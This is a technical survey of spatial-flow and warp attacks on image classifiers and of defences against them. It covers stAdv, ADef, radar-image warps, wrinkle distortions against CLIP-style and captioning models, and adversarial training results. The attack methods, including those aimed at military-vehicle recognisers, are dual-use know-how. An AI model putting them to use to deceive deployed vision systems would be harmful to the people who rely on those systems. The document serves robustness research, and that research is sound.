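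Recolouring can change flat areas, which flows can't, and it can change pixels by more than the usual noise bound allows. But it can't treat two pixels of the same colour differently. Laidlaw and Feizi study a simple combination of recolouring and noise, in which the attacker brightens or darkens a whole greyscale image and then adds noise. They prove that this can produce images that neither change can produce alone, as long as at least one pixel isn't too dark. Their proof doesn't cover flows.

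Their experiments combine all three components. The next table gives results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training designed for additive noise. The network classifies 84.4% of clean images correctly.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Recolouring | 59.2% |
| Noise | 53.6% |
| Flow | 26.6% |
| Recolouring + noise | 22.0% |
| Recolouring + flow | 17.5% |
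| Flow + noise | 8.6% |
| All three | 5.7% |

The flow contributes the most to the combined attack. Removing it raises accuracy by 16 percentage points, compared with 12 for the noise and 3 for the recolouring. This ranking depends on the limit chosen for each component, and nobody has shown that changes at those limits are equally visible. Even a network trained on all three components together kept only 3.6% accuracy under attack.

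### Warped radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from microwave echoes recorded by a moving aircraft or satellite. In January 2026, Zhang, Qin and colleagues used their nine-point spline warp, SRAW, to attack networks that recognise military vehicles in such images. They used images from MSTAR, a public collection covering ten types of vehicle.

The nine control points form a 3-by-3 grid. The middle point sits on the vehicle and can move only a little, while the eight around it can move further, so most of the deformation falls on the background. The reasoning is that radar classifiers depend heavily on background clutter, which an attacker can bend without altering the vehicle much. At each step, the attack averages gradients from several warped copies of the image because a single gradient can be noisy.

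With full access to each of eight undefended networks, SRAW succeeded on an average of 78.62% of correctly classified images. The best of eight other attacks, MEFA, reached 74.11%, and PGD reached 72.95%.

The lead is hard to interpret because the baselines look weak. PGD normally fools undefended networks almost every time, but here it left more than a quarter of the images correctly classified, even though the reported image quality implies an average change of about 7 levels per pixel. On three of the eight networks, the single-step FGSM did better than PGD, which usually means PGD's settings were poor.

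SRAW had the lowest LPIPS distance (0.293, against 0.344 for PGD) and the highest SSIM (0.57). These distortions are large compared with those of the photographic attacks above, though both measures may behave differently on grainy radar images. SRAW's lead in success rate was larger against an adversarially trained ResNet, where it succeeded on 62.95% of images and the next best attack on 50.42%.

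These experiments all used stored images. Zhang, Qin and colleagues say that producing the warp physically remains challenging, because the image depends on the radar's geometry and on how objects scatter microwaves. They suggest deceptive jamming, in which a transmitter sends false echoes, as a possible way to do it.

### Wrinkles and vision-language models

Some vision-language models, such as CLIP, classify an image by finding the label whose text matches it best, without training on those particular classes. Others write captions or answer questions about an image. In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) attacked both kinds with warps that imitate creased paper or cloth.

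The attack first builds an imaginary height map $z$ of the wrinkled surface, then moves pixels in proportion to its slope:

$$z(u,v) = \sum_k a_k\,\phi_k(d_k)\,e^{-\lambda_k d_k}, \qquad \Delta u = \gamma_u \frac{\partial z}{\partial u}, \quad \Delta v = \gamma_v \frac{\partial z}{\partial v}.$$

Each term in the sum is a set of ripples around a randomly placed centre. Here $d_k$ is the distance from that centre, $\phi_k$ is a wave, $a_k$ sets its height and $\lambda_k$ sets how quickly it fades. The sum combines large, medium and small wrinkles. The attacker controls only a few numbers and needs no gradients. A genetic algorithm keeps the best of eight candidates, recombines and mutates them, and may test up to 350 versions of each image.

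The test set had 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The table gives the accuracy of four CLIP-type models. Both comparison attacks change the lighting, one by adding shadows and the other, ITA, by altering the illumination.

| Model | Clean | Shadow | ITA | Wrinkles, random | Wrinkles, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 84% | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 82% | 64% | 68% | 58% |
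| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 95% | 84% | 75% | 66% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 79% | 51% | 53% | 42% |

The "random" version presumably picks the wrinkle settings without searching for good ones. If so, most of the attack's effect comes from wrinkling the image at all, and the search adds only 9 to 11 percentage points. The models would then have a general weakness to heavily distorted images, which differs from the weakness to small, precisely chosen displacements that stAdv exploits.

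After the warp, the attack also changes brightness by multiplying each pixel by a factor that follows the height map. The allowed settings keep this factor between 0.4 and 1.2. Hu and colleagues describe the adjustment as mild, although at the lower end the picture loses more than half its brightness. They don't test the warp without it, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the brightness change rather than the warp. They also don't compare their method with stAdv or any other flow attack.

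They then showed the same altered pictures to captioning and question-answering models and used GPT-4 to grade the output. OpenFlamingo's caption score fell from 70.2 to 30.2, and LLaVA-1.5's from 78.6 to 54.5. LLaVA-1.5's share of correct answers to questions fell from 68% to 45%, and ITA lowered it almost as far, to 48%. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models now in use.

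In GPT-4o's ratings, the optimised wrinkles looked more natural than most of the lighting and shadow attacks, but clearly less natural than the original images. The originals scored 3.65, the wrinkles 2.29 to 2.72, and the lighting and shadow attacks 1.78 to 2.32.

### Skull shapes for planning surgery

Friedrich and colleagues use an attack of this type to help plan facial feminisation surgery for transgender women, in which surgeons reshape bones such as the jaw and forehead. Surgeons plan much of this by experience. The method, AutoFFS, searches for a smooth deformation of a patient's skull that makes sex classifiers label it female. The result is meant to suggest which bones to change and by how much.

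In an ordinary attack, a person should still see the original class, but here people should see the new class that the classifiers predict. The main danger is therefore a deformation that changes the classifiers' predictions without making the skull look different to people. To guard against this, Friedrich and colleagues use the smooth spline field and its penalties, and attack six classifiers at once, giving the most weight to whichever is furthest from predicting the new class. Each classifier must also assign the new class to a mirror image of the skull, which encourages symmetry. Without the spline and the penalties, the method produced noise-like changes of no use to a surgeon.

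The data were 444 magnetic resonance scans of patients with multiple sclerosis, a disease that leaves the skull unaffected. Two classifiers held out of the search for evaluation gave the target label to every deformed skull in the test set. When the search used only one classifier, the rate fell to about 71%, so a deformation that produces the target label on one network often fails to do so on others.

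The largest changes were in the chin, brow ridges, forehead and cheekbones, where anthropologists also find differences between the sexes, although nothing in the method specified these regions. Eleven human raters identified the sex of real skulls correctly 81% of the time and saw the intended sex in 63% of the deformed ones. The classifiers thus assigned the intended sex considerably more often than the raters did, though part of the gap may arise because the method leaves the back of the skull and its overall size unchanged.

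No surgeon has operated from these plans in the published work, and the method doesn't yet model skin and other soft tissue. The scans came from a single Swiss patient group, which limits how well the classifiers represent skulls in general.

### Tests on real objects

No one has tried these attacks on a physical object. The skull scans come from real people, but the deformation of the scans, the radar warps and the wrinkles exist only in the computer.

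Most physical attacks on classifiers use printed patterns. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reviews examples on spectacle frames, road signs and clothing. One clothing attack models how cloth deforms, but only to keep the printed pattern working when the fabric moves.

Small flows would be difficult to reproduce on physical objects. A half-pixel displacement has no fixed size on an object, because the same printed shift covers half as many pixels when the camera is twice as far away. The camera also blurs and resamples the scene. Wrinkles are large enough to survive these changes, so they are the most plausible candidate for a physical test. An attacker would still have to crease a poster or shirt into the computed shape and hold it there while the camera took the picture.

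## How networks trained on additive attacks hold up

An Lp-trained network learns to give an image the same label when its pixel values change slightly. Flow attacks can still fool it, but published success rates range from 7% to 99% of images. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests in the images used, the size of the pixel changes allowed in training, the limit on displacement, and whether the attacker could use the defended network to compute the flow.

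### The 2018 results against PGD-trained networks

Xiao and colleagues trained their five network designs for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in three ways: on FGSM images, on PGD images, and on adversarial images made using other networks (ensemble adversarial training). The training bounds were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives attack success rates against the PGD-trained versions.

| Network | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | stAdv |
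|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 2.96% | 48.38% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.82% |
| MNIST, model C | 2.1% | 0.98% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

stAdv succeeded on 28% to 50% of MNIST images and 32% to 49% of CIFAR-10 images, while the additive attacks managed 1% to 23%. To interpret these numbers, one has to know whether Xiao and colleagues optimised the flows against the defended networks or computed them on ordinary networks and transferred them.

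The paper is ambiguous about whether the adversarial examples were generated against the defended networks or transferred from undefended ones. It says that the examples come from "the white-box setting", but also that the tests use examples "generated against model A, B, and C", its names for the undefended networks. It uses the phrase "perfect knowledge adaptive attack" only for a separate test of a blurring defence. This wording suggests that the examples were transferred.

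The results for additive attacks are stronger evidence. Against the FGSM-trained ResNet-32, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 11.9% of images. When Jordan and colleagues ran PGD directly on an FGSM-trained ResNet-32 with the same 8/255 bound, its accuracy fell to 0.49%. A direct Carlini-Wagner attack should have lowered accuracy nearly as far.

The wide ResNet allows a second check, because Xiao and colleagues took its design from Mądry and colleagues' code. Mądry and colleagues' defended network misclassified 12.7% of clean images and 14.0% of images under attacks transferred from an ordinary network, so the transferred noise added only 1.3 percentage points. Direct PGD raised the error rate to 50.0%. In the 2018 table, the additive attacks succeeded 14.9% and 13.9% of the time.

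The stAdv figures are therefore almost certainly transfer rates, and an attacker with access to the defended network should succeed more often. They show that flows transfer to PGD-trained networks much more often than noise does. But the comparison favors the flows, because their displacement had no limit, while the noise stayed within the perturbation bound used in training.

Transfer rates are also a poor way to rank defences. In the 2018 table, stAdv fooled the PGD-trained ResNet-32 more often than the FGSM-trained one, which it fooled on 43.36% of images. Under Jordan and colleagues' direct attack, the PGD-trained network did better, keeping 14.02% accuracy compared with 2.56% for the FGSM-trained one.

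Xiao and colleagues also tested transfer on a photograph of a cinema. They altered it with FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and stAdv, and an ordinary Inception-v3 labelled all three versions "missile". A publicly available, adversarially trained Inception-v3 labelled both additive versions "cinema" but still labelled the warped version "missile". One photograph can't establish a success rate, and they report none for defended ImageNet networks.

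### Direct attacks on CIFAR-10 networks

Two studies from 2019 optimised flows against the defended networks themselves. The next table gives accuracies, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The first three rows are from Jordan and colleagues and the last three from Laidlaw and Feizi, whose paper doesn't state its flow cap.

| Training | Flow cap | Clean images | Additive attack, 8/255 | Flow attack |
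|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6 pixels | 92.4% | 0.0% | 1.75% |
| FGSM | 1.6 pixels | 90.07% | 0.49% | 2.56% |
| PGD | 1.6 pixels | 81.28% | 38.14% | 14.02% |
| Ordinary | not stated | 92.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| PGD | not stated | 84.8% | 30.6% | 16.0% |
| TRADES | not stated | 84.4% | 53.6% | 26.6% |

PGD training, which includes no flow attacks, raises accuracy under a flow attack from 1% or 2% to about 15%. The attack still fools the network on more than four in five of the images that it classifies correctly when they are clean.

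TRADES does better, scoring 26.6%. It trains the network on clean images and adds a penalty for any change in its output under an additive attack. Its score is slightly above the 26.2% of a network that Laidlaw and Feizi trained on stAdv itself, but the networks differ in other ways. Their figure captions describe the TRADES network as a WideResNet, while the others are small ResNet-32s. The others also started from an ordinary network and then trained on batches that were half clean. The TRADES network's advantage could come from its size, its training method or both, so the result is only weak evidence that additive training can replace flow training.

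Jordan and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because all their networks have the same design. Their flow-trained network kept 23.90% accuracy and their PGD-trained network kept 14.02%, so training on the wrong kind of attack lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

All these accuracies are upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them. Laidlaw and Feizi also ran their attack with 100 optimisation steps instead of 300, which left the PGD-trained network with 17.8% accuracy and the TRADES network with 30.9%, 2 to 4 points more than the longer attack did. They don't report results beyond 300 steps.

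### Why ADef seldom succeeded on MNIST

Alaifari and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result on digits. They trained their two MNIST networks on PGD with a bound of 0.3 and attacked them directly with ADef. It fooled the PGD-trained versions on 6.67% of images for MNIST-A and 20.35% for MNIST-B, compared with more than 99% for the ordinary versions. PGD succeeded on just under 6% for both PGD-trained networks, so MNIST-A resisted flows almost as well as the noise it had trained on.

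The table shows the results for PGD-trained and TRADES-trained networks on one scale. For the two 2019 studies, the share fooled is the fraction of correctly classified images that were misclassified after the attack.

| Attack | Images | Flow computed on | Displacement limit | Share fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADef | MNIST | defended network | 3 pixels | 7% and 20% |
| stAdv, 2018 | MNIST | ordinary network, probably | none | 28% to 50% |
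| stAdv, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | ordinary network, probably | none | 32% to 49% |
| stAdv, PGD training | CIFAR-10 | defended network | 1.6 pixels | 83% |
| stAdv, PGD training | CIFAR-10 | defended network | not stated | 81% |
| stAdv, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | defended network | not stated | 68% |

ADef's low success rates may be due to the dataset or the solver. The displacement limit can't explain them, since 3 pixels on a digit is a looser limit than 1.6 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image.

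The perturbations allowed in training cover far more of the changes a flow can make on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. A pixel value can change by at most 1, which is 3.3 times the MNIST bound of 0.3 but 32 times the CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255. A flow can move a straight black-white edge by 0.3 pixel on MNIST without exceeding the bound, but by only 0.03 pixel on CIFAR-10.

Digits also allow a simple defence. If the network treated every value below 0.5 as black and every value above 0.5 as white, noise of up to 0.3 could not affect a digit drawn in pure black and white. The same rule would cancel any flow that shifts straight edges by less than half a pixel. No such rule would work for colour photographs, because their intermediate values carry information.

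ADef may have made these networks look stronger than they are, because it doesn't search for the best flow within the 3-pixel limit. Without smoothing, its step length is the gap between the logits divided by that gap's sensitivity to displacement. If PGD training makes the network's output nearly flat around an image, the sensitivity is tiny and the step can go far past 3 pixels, even when a flow within the limit would fool the network.

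There is some evidence that ADef missed flows of up to 3 pixels that would have fooled these networks. With full access to the PGD-trained MNIST-B, ADef fooled it on 20.35% of images. Flows from stAdv fooled the PGD-trained model C, which has the same layers, on 28.13%, even though they were probably computed on an ordinary network. Transferred attacks normally succeed less often than direct ones. This isn't conclusive, because the stAdv flows could be longer than 3 pixels and the two groups trained their networks separately. Either way, ADef's success rates are only lower bounds on how often a 3-pixel flow can fool these networks.

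Alaifari and colleagues call only the PGD-trained MNIST-A network "truly robust" against ADef, and say that similar tests on ImageNet would make the result more conclusive.

### Evaluations from 2022 and 2025

More recent tests on CIFAR-10 give lower accuracies than the 2019 studies. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, counted an image as correctly classified only if the network withstood both stAdv and the additive attack it was trained on. By this measure, three network designs trained with PGD at 8/255 had accuracies between 2.28% and 7.31%.

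*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) tested networks against twelve kinds of attack. The paper is mainly about updating a network as new attacks appear, but it also reports results for networks trained on only one additive attack. The accuracies below are for WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 against either L-infinity attacks at 8/255 or L2 attacks at a radius of 0.5.

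| Attack | L-infinity-trained | L2-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.53% | 91.08% |
| Additive, L-infinity, 8/255 | 50.98% | 29.38% |
| Additive, L2, 0.5 | 59.36% | 70.02% |
| stAdv, bound 0.05 | 6.34% | 0.79% |
| Elastic | 51.00% | 45.13% |
| Recolouring | 56.27% | 33.69% |
| Snow | 36.79% | 24.59% |
| Pixel | 20.57% | 14.99% |
| Glitch | 75.94% | 80.30% |

stAdv was the most damaging of the twelve attacks for both networks, by a wide margin. The paper attributes the 0.05 bound to Xiao and colleagues, but their paper sets no limit on displacement. The 0.05 in it is the weight on the smoothness penalty. If the new bound is in coordinates from −1 to 1, it allows 0.8 pixel in each direction, half of what Jordan and colleagues allowed.

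The accuracy of 6.34% is less than half of Jordan and colleagues' 14.02%, even though the cap is probably tighter, the attack took only 20 steps, and the network resists additive noise better. Jordan and colleagues' smoothness penalty may be the reason. With a weight of 0.05, a random jitter at the full 1.6 pixels incurs a penalty of about 20 if the program stores the flow in coordinates and over 300 if it stores it in pixels. The attacker is unlikely to gain that much in margin, so the penalty rules out many rough flows that the cap would allow and that an attack with a lighter penalty could use.

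Both networks kept over 44 percentage points more accuracy under Elastic, the other flow attack in the table, than under stAdv. Kang and colleagues designed Elastic to filter the flow heavily, so that neighbouring pixels move nearly together. The gap suggests that Lp-trained networks handle coherent warps fairly well and fail mainly when pixels shuffle within small regions. But the two attacks are not matched in size, and Elastic's default settings may require it to make the network predict a chosen label, which is harder than causing any error.

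The flow results above all come from networks that are no longer the strongest available. The best CIFAR-10 network in the RobustBench catalogue has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 51% for this WideResNet.

### Larger photographs

On larger images, the outcome depends heavily on the norm ball used in training. In the 2022 study by Dai and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with L-infinity noise of 8/255 on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet, kept 34.27% accuracy under stAdv and its training attack combined. The same design kept 4.38% on CIFAR-10 and 3.99% on CIFAR-100. The number of classes can't fully explain the difference, since ImageNette and CIFAR-10 both have ten. The study identifies its stAdv bound only as the original one from 2018.

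When a network of the same design was trained on ImageNette with L2 noise of radius 0.5, its accuracy under the combined attack was only 1.27%. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, noise of up to 8/255 can reach an L2 distance of 12.2, so training with a radius of 0.5 covers only tiny perturbations and does little to make the network resistant to any attack.

The ranking changes when the L2 balls are of a more comparable size. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels and tested them against five kinds of attack. They compared L-infinity bounds from 1/255 to 16/255 with L2 radii from about 1.2 to 18.8. L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than L-infinity training against L-infinity noise, but higher accuracy against every other attack, including elastic warps.

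The elastic attacks in that study capped pixel displacements at values from 0.25 to 16 pixels before smoothing. Each attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label and took 100 steps. The researchers say they aren't confident that even 100 steps fully solve the optimisation, so the networks may be weaker against elastic warps than measured.

They also show that the choice of sizes can mislead. When they deliberately picked unmatched ranges for the different attacks, the elastic attack appeared stronger than it did in the full results. They recommend a smallest size that barely affects the accuracy of a network trained on it, and a largest size that either lowers accuracy substantially or confuses people. Testing at a single cap, as in all the CIFAR-10 results above, can't show whether a ranking of defences holds at other sizes.

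In their later benchmark, Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks and again found that L-infinity training generalised poorly to other attacks. Adversarial training alone could hardly improve on the baseline set by L2 training, and training on both kinds of noise together added little.

### Is the problem that flows are new to the network?

One explanation for these results is that adversarial training protects only against the attacks it includes. Jordan and colleagues take this view, and in their tests the best defence against each single attack was usually a network trained on that attack.

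Novelty clearly contributes to the failure, but it can't explain its size. The L-infinity-trained network in the 2025 study had never seen elastic warps, recolouring or glitches either, and it kept more than half of its accuracy under each of them. Networks trained on stAdv kept only 24% to 26% accuracy under it, so flows of this kind seem hard to resist even for a network that has seen them.

Another explanation is that flows move images outside the training ball. PGD training doesn't constrain how the network behaves there, so its logits may change sharply just beyond the boundary. This fits well with the results on MNIST, where the ball covers much larger edge movements, and with the contrast between the tiny L2 ball and the larger L-infinity ball on ImageNette.

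Networks trained on additive attacks can still withstand some changes outside the ball. One version of Laidlaw and Feizi's recolouring attack may change each colour value by up to 0.1, about three times the 8/255 bound, yet their PGD-trained network kept 74.9% accuracy under it. The kind of change seems to matter as well as its size. Recolouring treats all pixels of the same colour alike, so it preserves edges between regions, while a flow acts mainly at edges.

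Nobody seems to have published a direct test. One could sort the warped images by their L-infinity distance from the originals and check whether a single Lp-trained network's errors start to rise at the edge of its training ball.

### Why additive training helps at all

A small flow has nearly the same effect as adding the displacement times the image gradient to each pixel. Suppose the brightness near a pixel changes by 0.1 per pixel horizontally and not at all vertically. A horizontal displacement of 0.3 pixels then changes that pixel's brightness by 0.03, just inside the 8/255 bound. If every pixel's change stays within the bound, additive training already covers the resulting image.

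Additive training also gives some protection against flow attacks that change pixel values by more than the perturbations used in training. Xia and Li's inequality limits the loss gradient for the flow in terms of the gradient for the pixel values. Additive training tends to shrink the pixel gradient, which lowers the limit on how quickly a small displacement can raise the loss.

The protection works mostly in one direction. PGD-trained networks keep 14% to 16% accuracy under flows, while flow-trained ones keep less than 1% under additive noise. This is because noise can reproduce the effect of a small flow by changing only the edges. Training on flows leaves flat areas unprotected, since a flow can't reproduce noise there.

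Among the three CIFAR-10 designs in the 2022 study, the one that resisted noise best was not the one that resisted flows best, which suggests that similarity to noise does not fully explain how well a network resists flows. All three were trained on L-infinity noise of 8/255, and the last column shows how many images withstood both attacks.

| Network | Clean images | Additive attack | stAdv and additive attack |
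|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.67% | 44.36% | 7.31% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 4.38% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 85.93% | 49.86% | 2.28% |

Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but they show that good resistance to noise doesn't guarantee even moderate resistance to flows. This is consistent with Xia and Li's inequality, which gives only an upper limit. A flow attack depends on the network's pixel gradient at edges, which can be large even when the average gradient is small.

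### Limiting how far the logits move

The 2025 study by Dai and colleagues also changes the additive training itself. It adds a penalty on the distance between a network's logits for the clean image and for the attacked one. The motivation is a bound on the difference between the losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ that two attacks cause. Let $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ be the sets of images that the two attacks may produce from $x$. For $n$ randomly drawn images, with high probability,

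$$L_1 - L_2 \le \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x' \in C_1(x_i)} \|Z(x') - Z(x_i)\|_2 + \max_{x' \in C_2(x_i)} \|Z(x') - Z(x_i)\|_2\Big) + D.$$

Here $M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and $D$ allows for the random choice of images. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, $D$ is about 1.4% of the largest possible loss. The bound does not require either set to contain the other, so it applies to a flow attack and an additive attack.

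If the first attack is a flow and the second is noise, additive training with the penalty directly reduces only the noise term, so the flow term could stay large. The 2022 study defines an "expansion function" that would link the two terms by limiting how much a network's features can vary under a new attack, given how much they vary under the training attack. It proves that such a function exists for linear features and Lp balls, but does not prove this for flows.

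In the experiments, the penalty helped a lot against flow attacks, although none of the networks in the next table were trained on them. The "noise" version of the penalty measures the logit distance under large random noise instead of an optimised attack.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean images | Attack used in training | stAdv, bound 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% |
| L2 with penalty | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% |
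| L-infinity | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% |
| L-infinity with penalty | 83.18% | 51.47% | 19.50% |
| L-infinity with noise penalty | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% |

The two L2-trained networks are equally accurate under L2 noise, but their accuracies under stAdv differ by 46 percentage points. Additive training evidently does little to determine how a network responds to flows.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The evaluation uses AutoAttack for L2 noise but only 20 gradient steps for stAdv, and Laidlaw and Feizi's results show that more steps can lower accuracy. The penalty also tends to shrink differences between logits. If the stAdv attack keeps a fixed weight on smoothness, fooling the network then improves the attack's objective by less, and the attack may produce a flow that is smooth but harmless. Running a capped attack for several hundred steps without the smoothness term would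 show how much of the 48% is real robustness.

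## Defences aimed at flow attacks

Besides training on noise, a defender who expects flow attacks can blur each image before classifying it, which is the simplest option, or train the network on warped images, which is the most common. The important test for any of these defences is an adaptive attack, which the attacker optimises with full knowledge of the defence.

### Blurring the image first

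The stAdv attack fooled unprotected networks on nearly every image. When Xiao and colleagues passed the warped images through a filter that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it, the networks recovered many of the correct labels.

| Network | Accuracy on warped images after filtering |
|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 59.00% |
| MNIST, model B | 64.22% |
| MNIST, model C | 79.71% |
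| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 45.12% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 50.12% |

The filter spreads the flow's changes over neighbouring pixels but doesn't reverse the flow. Suppose a flow has raised the last black pixel at an edge from 0 to 0.3. Averaging across the edge turns this into a rise of 0.1 in each of three pixels, so the total change stays the same. The recovery probably depends a lot on the setting $\kappa = 0$, which leaves the wrong label only narrowly ahead, so almost any further alteration can restore the correct label.

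Xiao and colleagues report that a blurring filter recovered around 70% of FGSM images and 80% of Carlini-Wagner images, compared with around 50% of their own warped images. They conclude that warped images resist blurring better, but the 50% figure applies only to their CIFAR-10 networks. On MNIST, the filter recovered up to 80% of the warped images.

They then added the averaging filter to the network as an extra layer and ran stAdv on the combined model. This adaptive attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Averaging is a fixed linear operation, so the gradient passes through it to the flow field. They don't report how much the filter reduces accuracy on clean images, but this hardly matters when the attack almost always succeeds.

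### Training on flows in 2019

Two groups trained CIFAR-10 networks on stAdv images generated during training, then attacked the resulting networks directly. The first three rows come from Jordan and colleagues, who capped displacement at 1.6 pixels, and the last three come from Laidlaw and Feizi.

| Trained on | Clean images | Flow attack | Noise, 8/255 | Flow and noise together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
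| Clean images only | 92.4% | 1.75% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Flows | 83.62% | 23.90% | 0.36% | 0.07% |
| Flows and noise | 82.07% | 24.30% | 36.71% | 9.74% |
| Clean images only | 92.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flows | 82.7% | 26.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Flows and noise | 82.1% | 21.9% | 35.4% | 7.6% |

Flow training lowers clean accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and the network still misclassifies three in four warped images. It also gives almost no protection against noise. If a defender accepts this loss of clean accuracy, adding noise to the training is worthwhile, since it lowers clean accuracy by at most another 1.6 points and raises accuracy under noise from less than 1% to over 35%. Neither version withstands attacks that combine flow and noise.

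Flow training did help against one attack that was not used in training. Jordan and colleagues' flow-trained network kept 71.41% accuracy under rotations of up to 7.5 degrees and shifts of up to 3.2 pixels, compared with 56.02% for the ordinary network and 58.91% for the noise-trained one. All three accuracies are probably too high, because Jordan and colleagues searched for the worst rotation by following gradients, which Engstrom and colleagues had found to be a poor method.

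Training on more attacks can also make a model less robust to flows. When Laidlaw and Feizi trained on flows, noise and recolouring at once, accuracy under flows alone fell to 3.5%, while clean accuracy rose to 88.9%. Half of each training batch was clean. My best guess is that the network, a small ResNet-32, could not fit the combined attack and learned mostly from the clean half.

### Why training on flows helped so little

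Oddly, training on PGD noise protected networks against ADef better than training on ADef images did. Alaifari and colleagues trained their two MNIST networks on ADef images, and ADef still fooled them on 54.16% and 45.07% of the digits. After PGD training, ADef fooled networks of the same designs on only 6.67% and 20.35%. PGD fooled the ADef-trained networks every time.

A likely cause is the attack used in training. ADef stops at the first wrong label, so the network trains on images that lie just across the boundary between two classes. PGD continues until it roughly maximises the loss inside the ball, so its training images are much harder. ADef training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.04 and 0.12 points, which also suggests that its training images were easy to learn.

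Which training method works better also depends on the dataset. Sun and colleagues trained with their combined flow and affine attack, which doesn't stop at the first wrong label. PGD training again gave better resistance to flows on MNIST, but training with the combined attack did better on CIFAR-10. ADef's early stopping therefore can't be the only reason PGD training does better on MNIST. The results fit the earlier explanation that the usual noise bound on MNIST already covers large movements of an edge.

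The 2019 stAdv training may have had a milder form of ADef's problem. If it used the same margin loss as the testing, the loss did not favour flows that misled the classifier further once the label was wrong. Laidlaw and Feizi also trained with 100 attack steps and tested with 300, so the test attack could find flows that the training attack had missed.

The flows may also be too large for any training procedure to get high accuracy. Jordan and colleagues' cap of 1.6 pixels lets a pixel take its neighbour's full value. Tightening the cap would be one way to test this.

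### Smaller flows, with noise

*Joint Adversarial Training* caps displacement at 0.3 pixel on CIFAR-10, about 1% of the image's width, and drops the smoothness penalty. At that cap, at least 62% of each pixel's new value still comes from its original value. Each training step makes two passes. The first updates the flow, and the second warps the original image with the new flow before updating the noise, so that the noise fits the warped image. Updating both in a single pass reduced accuracy under flow attacks from 68.0% to 44.9%.

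The next table shows a WideResNet's accuracy under untargeted 20-step attacks computed on the defended network. The first four rows use ordinary multi-step attacks in training. The last row uses a one-step version that needs less compute, along with a form of label smoothing, which softens the labels the network learns from.

| Trained on | Clean images | Flow, 0.3 pixel | Noise, 8/255 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
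| Clean images only | 95.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 85.7% | 45.6% | 44.9% | 11.6% |
| Flows | 91.0% | 70.8% | 18.7% | 13.4% |
| Both | 76.4% | 60.2% | 50.4% | 29.6% |
| Both, one-step | 92.1% | 68.0% | 64.0% | 53.1% |

Training on flows works when the flows are small. Accuracy under flows rises to 70.8%, while accuracy on clean images falls by 4.6 points. The gain over noise training is 25 points, compared with 10 for Jordan and colleagues. The network is also much larger than theirs, so the bigger gain can't be attributed entirely to the cap on flow size.

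I would not put much weight on the last row. When the noise attack ran for 100 steps instead of 20, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7%. A drop that large usually means the shorter attack was getting stuck. The paper gives no 100-step result for flows. It also reports that a network trained on noise of only 2/255 and flows of 0.1 pixel kept 67.5% accuracy under 100 steps of noise at 8/255. That is far above the 51% that a network of the same design reached in 2025 when trained at the full bound and tested with stronger attacks. Someone should run those stronger attacks on the jointly trained networks before anyone relies on the 68%.

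The improvement was smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, joint training kept 28.6% accuracy under flow attacks, compared with 24.6% for noise training. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 79.1% and 76.7%.

### Balancing several losses

A network that trains on flows, rotations, noise and clean images has to trade them off, and equal weights may let the strongest attack dominate. Sun and colleagues instead recompute the weights at every training step. With $L_0$ for the clean loss and $L_1$ to $L_3$ for the three attack losses, they choose weights $\alpha_i$ that minimise

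$$\sum_{i=0}^{3}\sum_{j=0}^{3} \mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_i L_i - \alpha_j L_j)^2\big]$$

subject to $\sum_i \alpha_i = 1$, $\alpha_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_{i=1}^{3} \alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}[L_i] = r$. The objective pulls the weighted losses towards each other. The number $r$ sets how much of the total comes from attacks, so a larger $r$ buys robustness with clean accuracy.

Their score for flows is the average accuracy over several attack strengths, which they describe as mild.

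| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 14.36% | 9.34% | 34.59% |
| PGD noise | 38.23% | 72.29% | 87.96% |
| Flow and affine | 27.59% | 83.63% | 88.75% |
| All losses, equal weights | 48.51% | 79.88% | 86.67% |
| All losses, recomputed weights | 58.70% | 80.38% | 87.39% |

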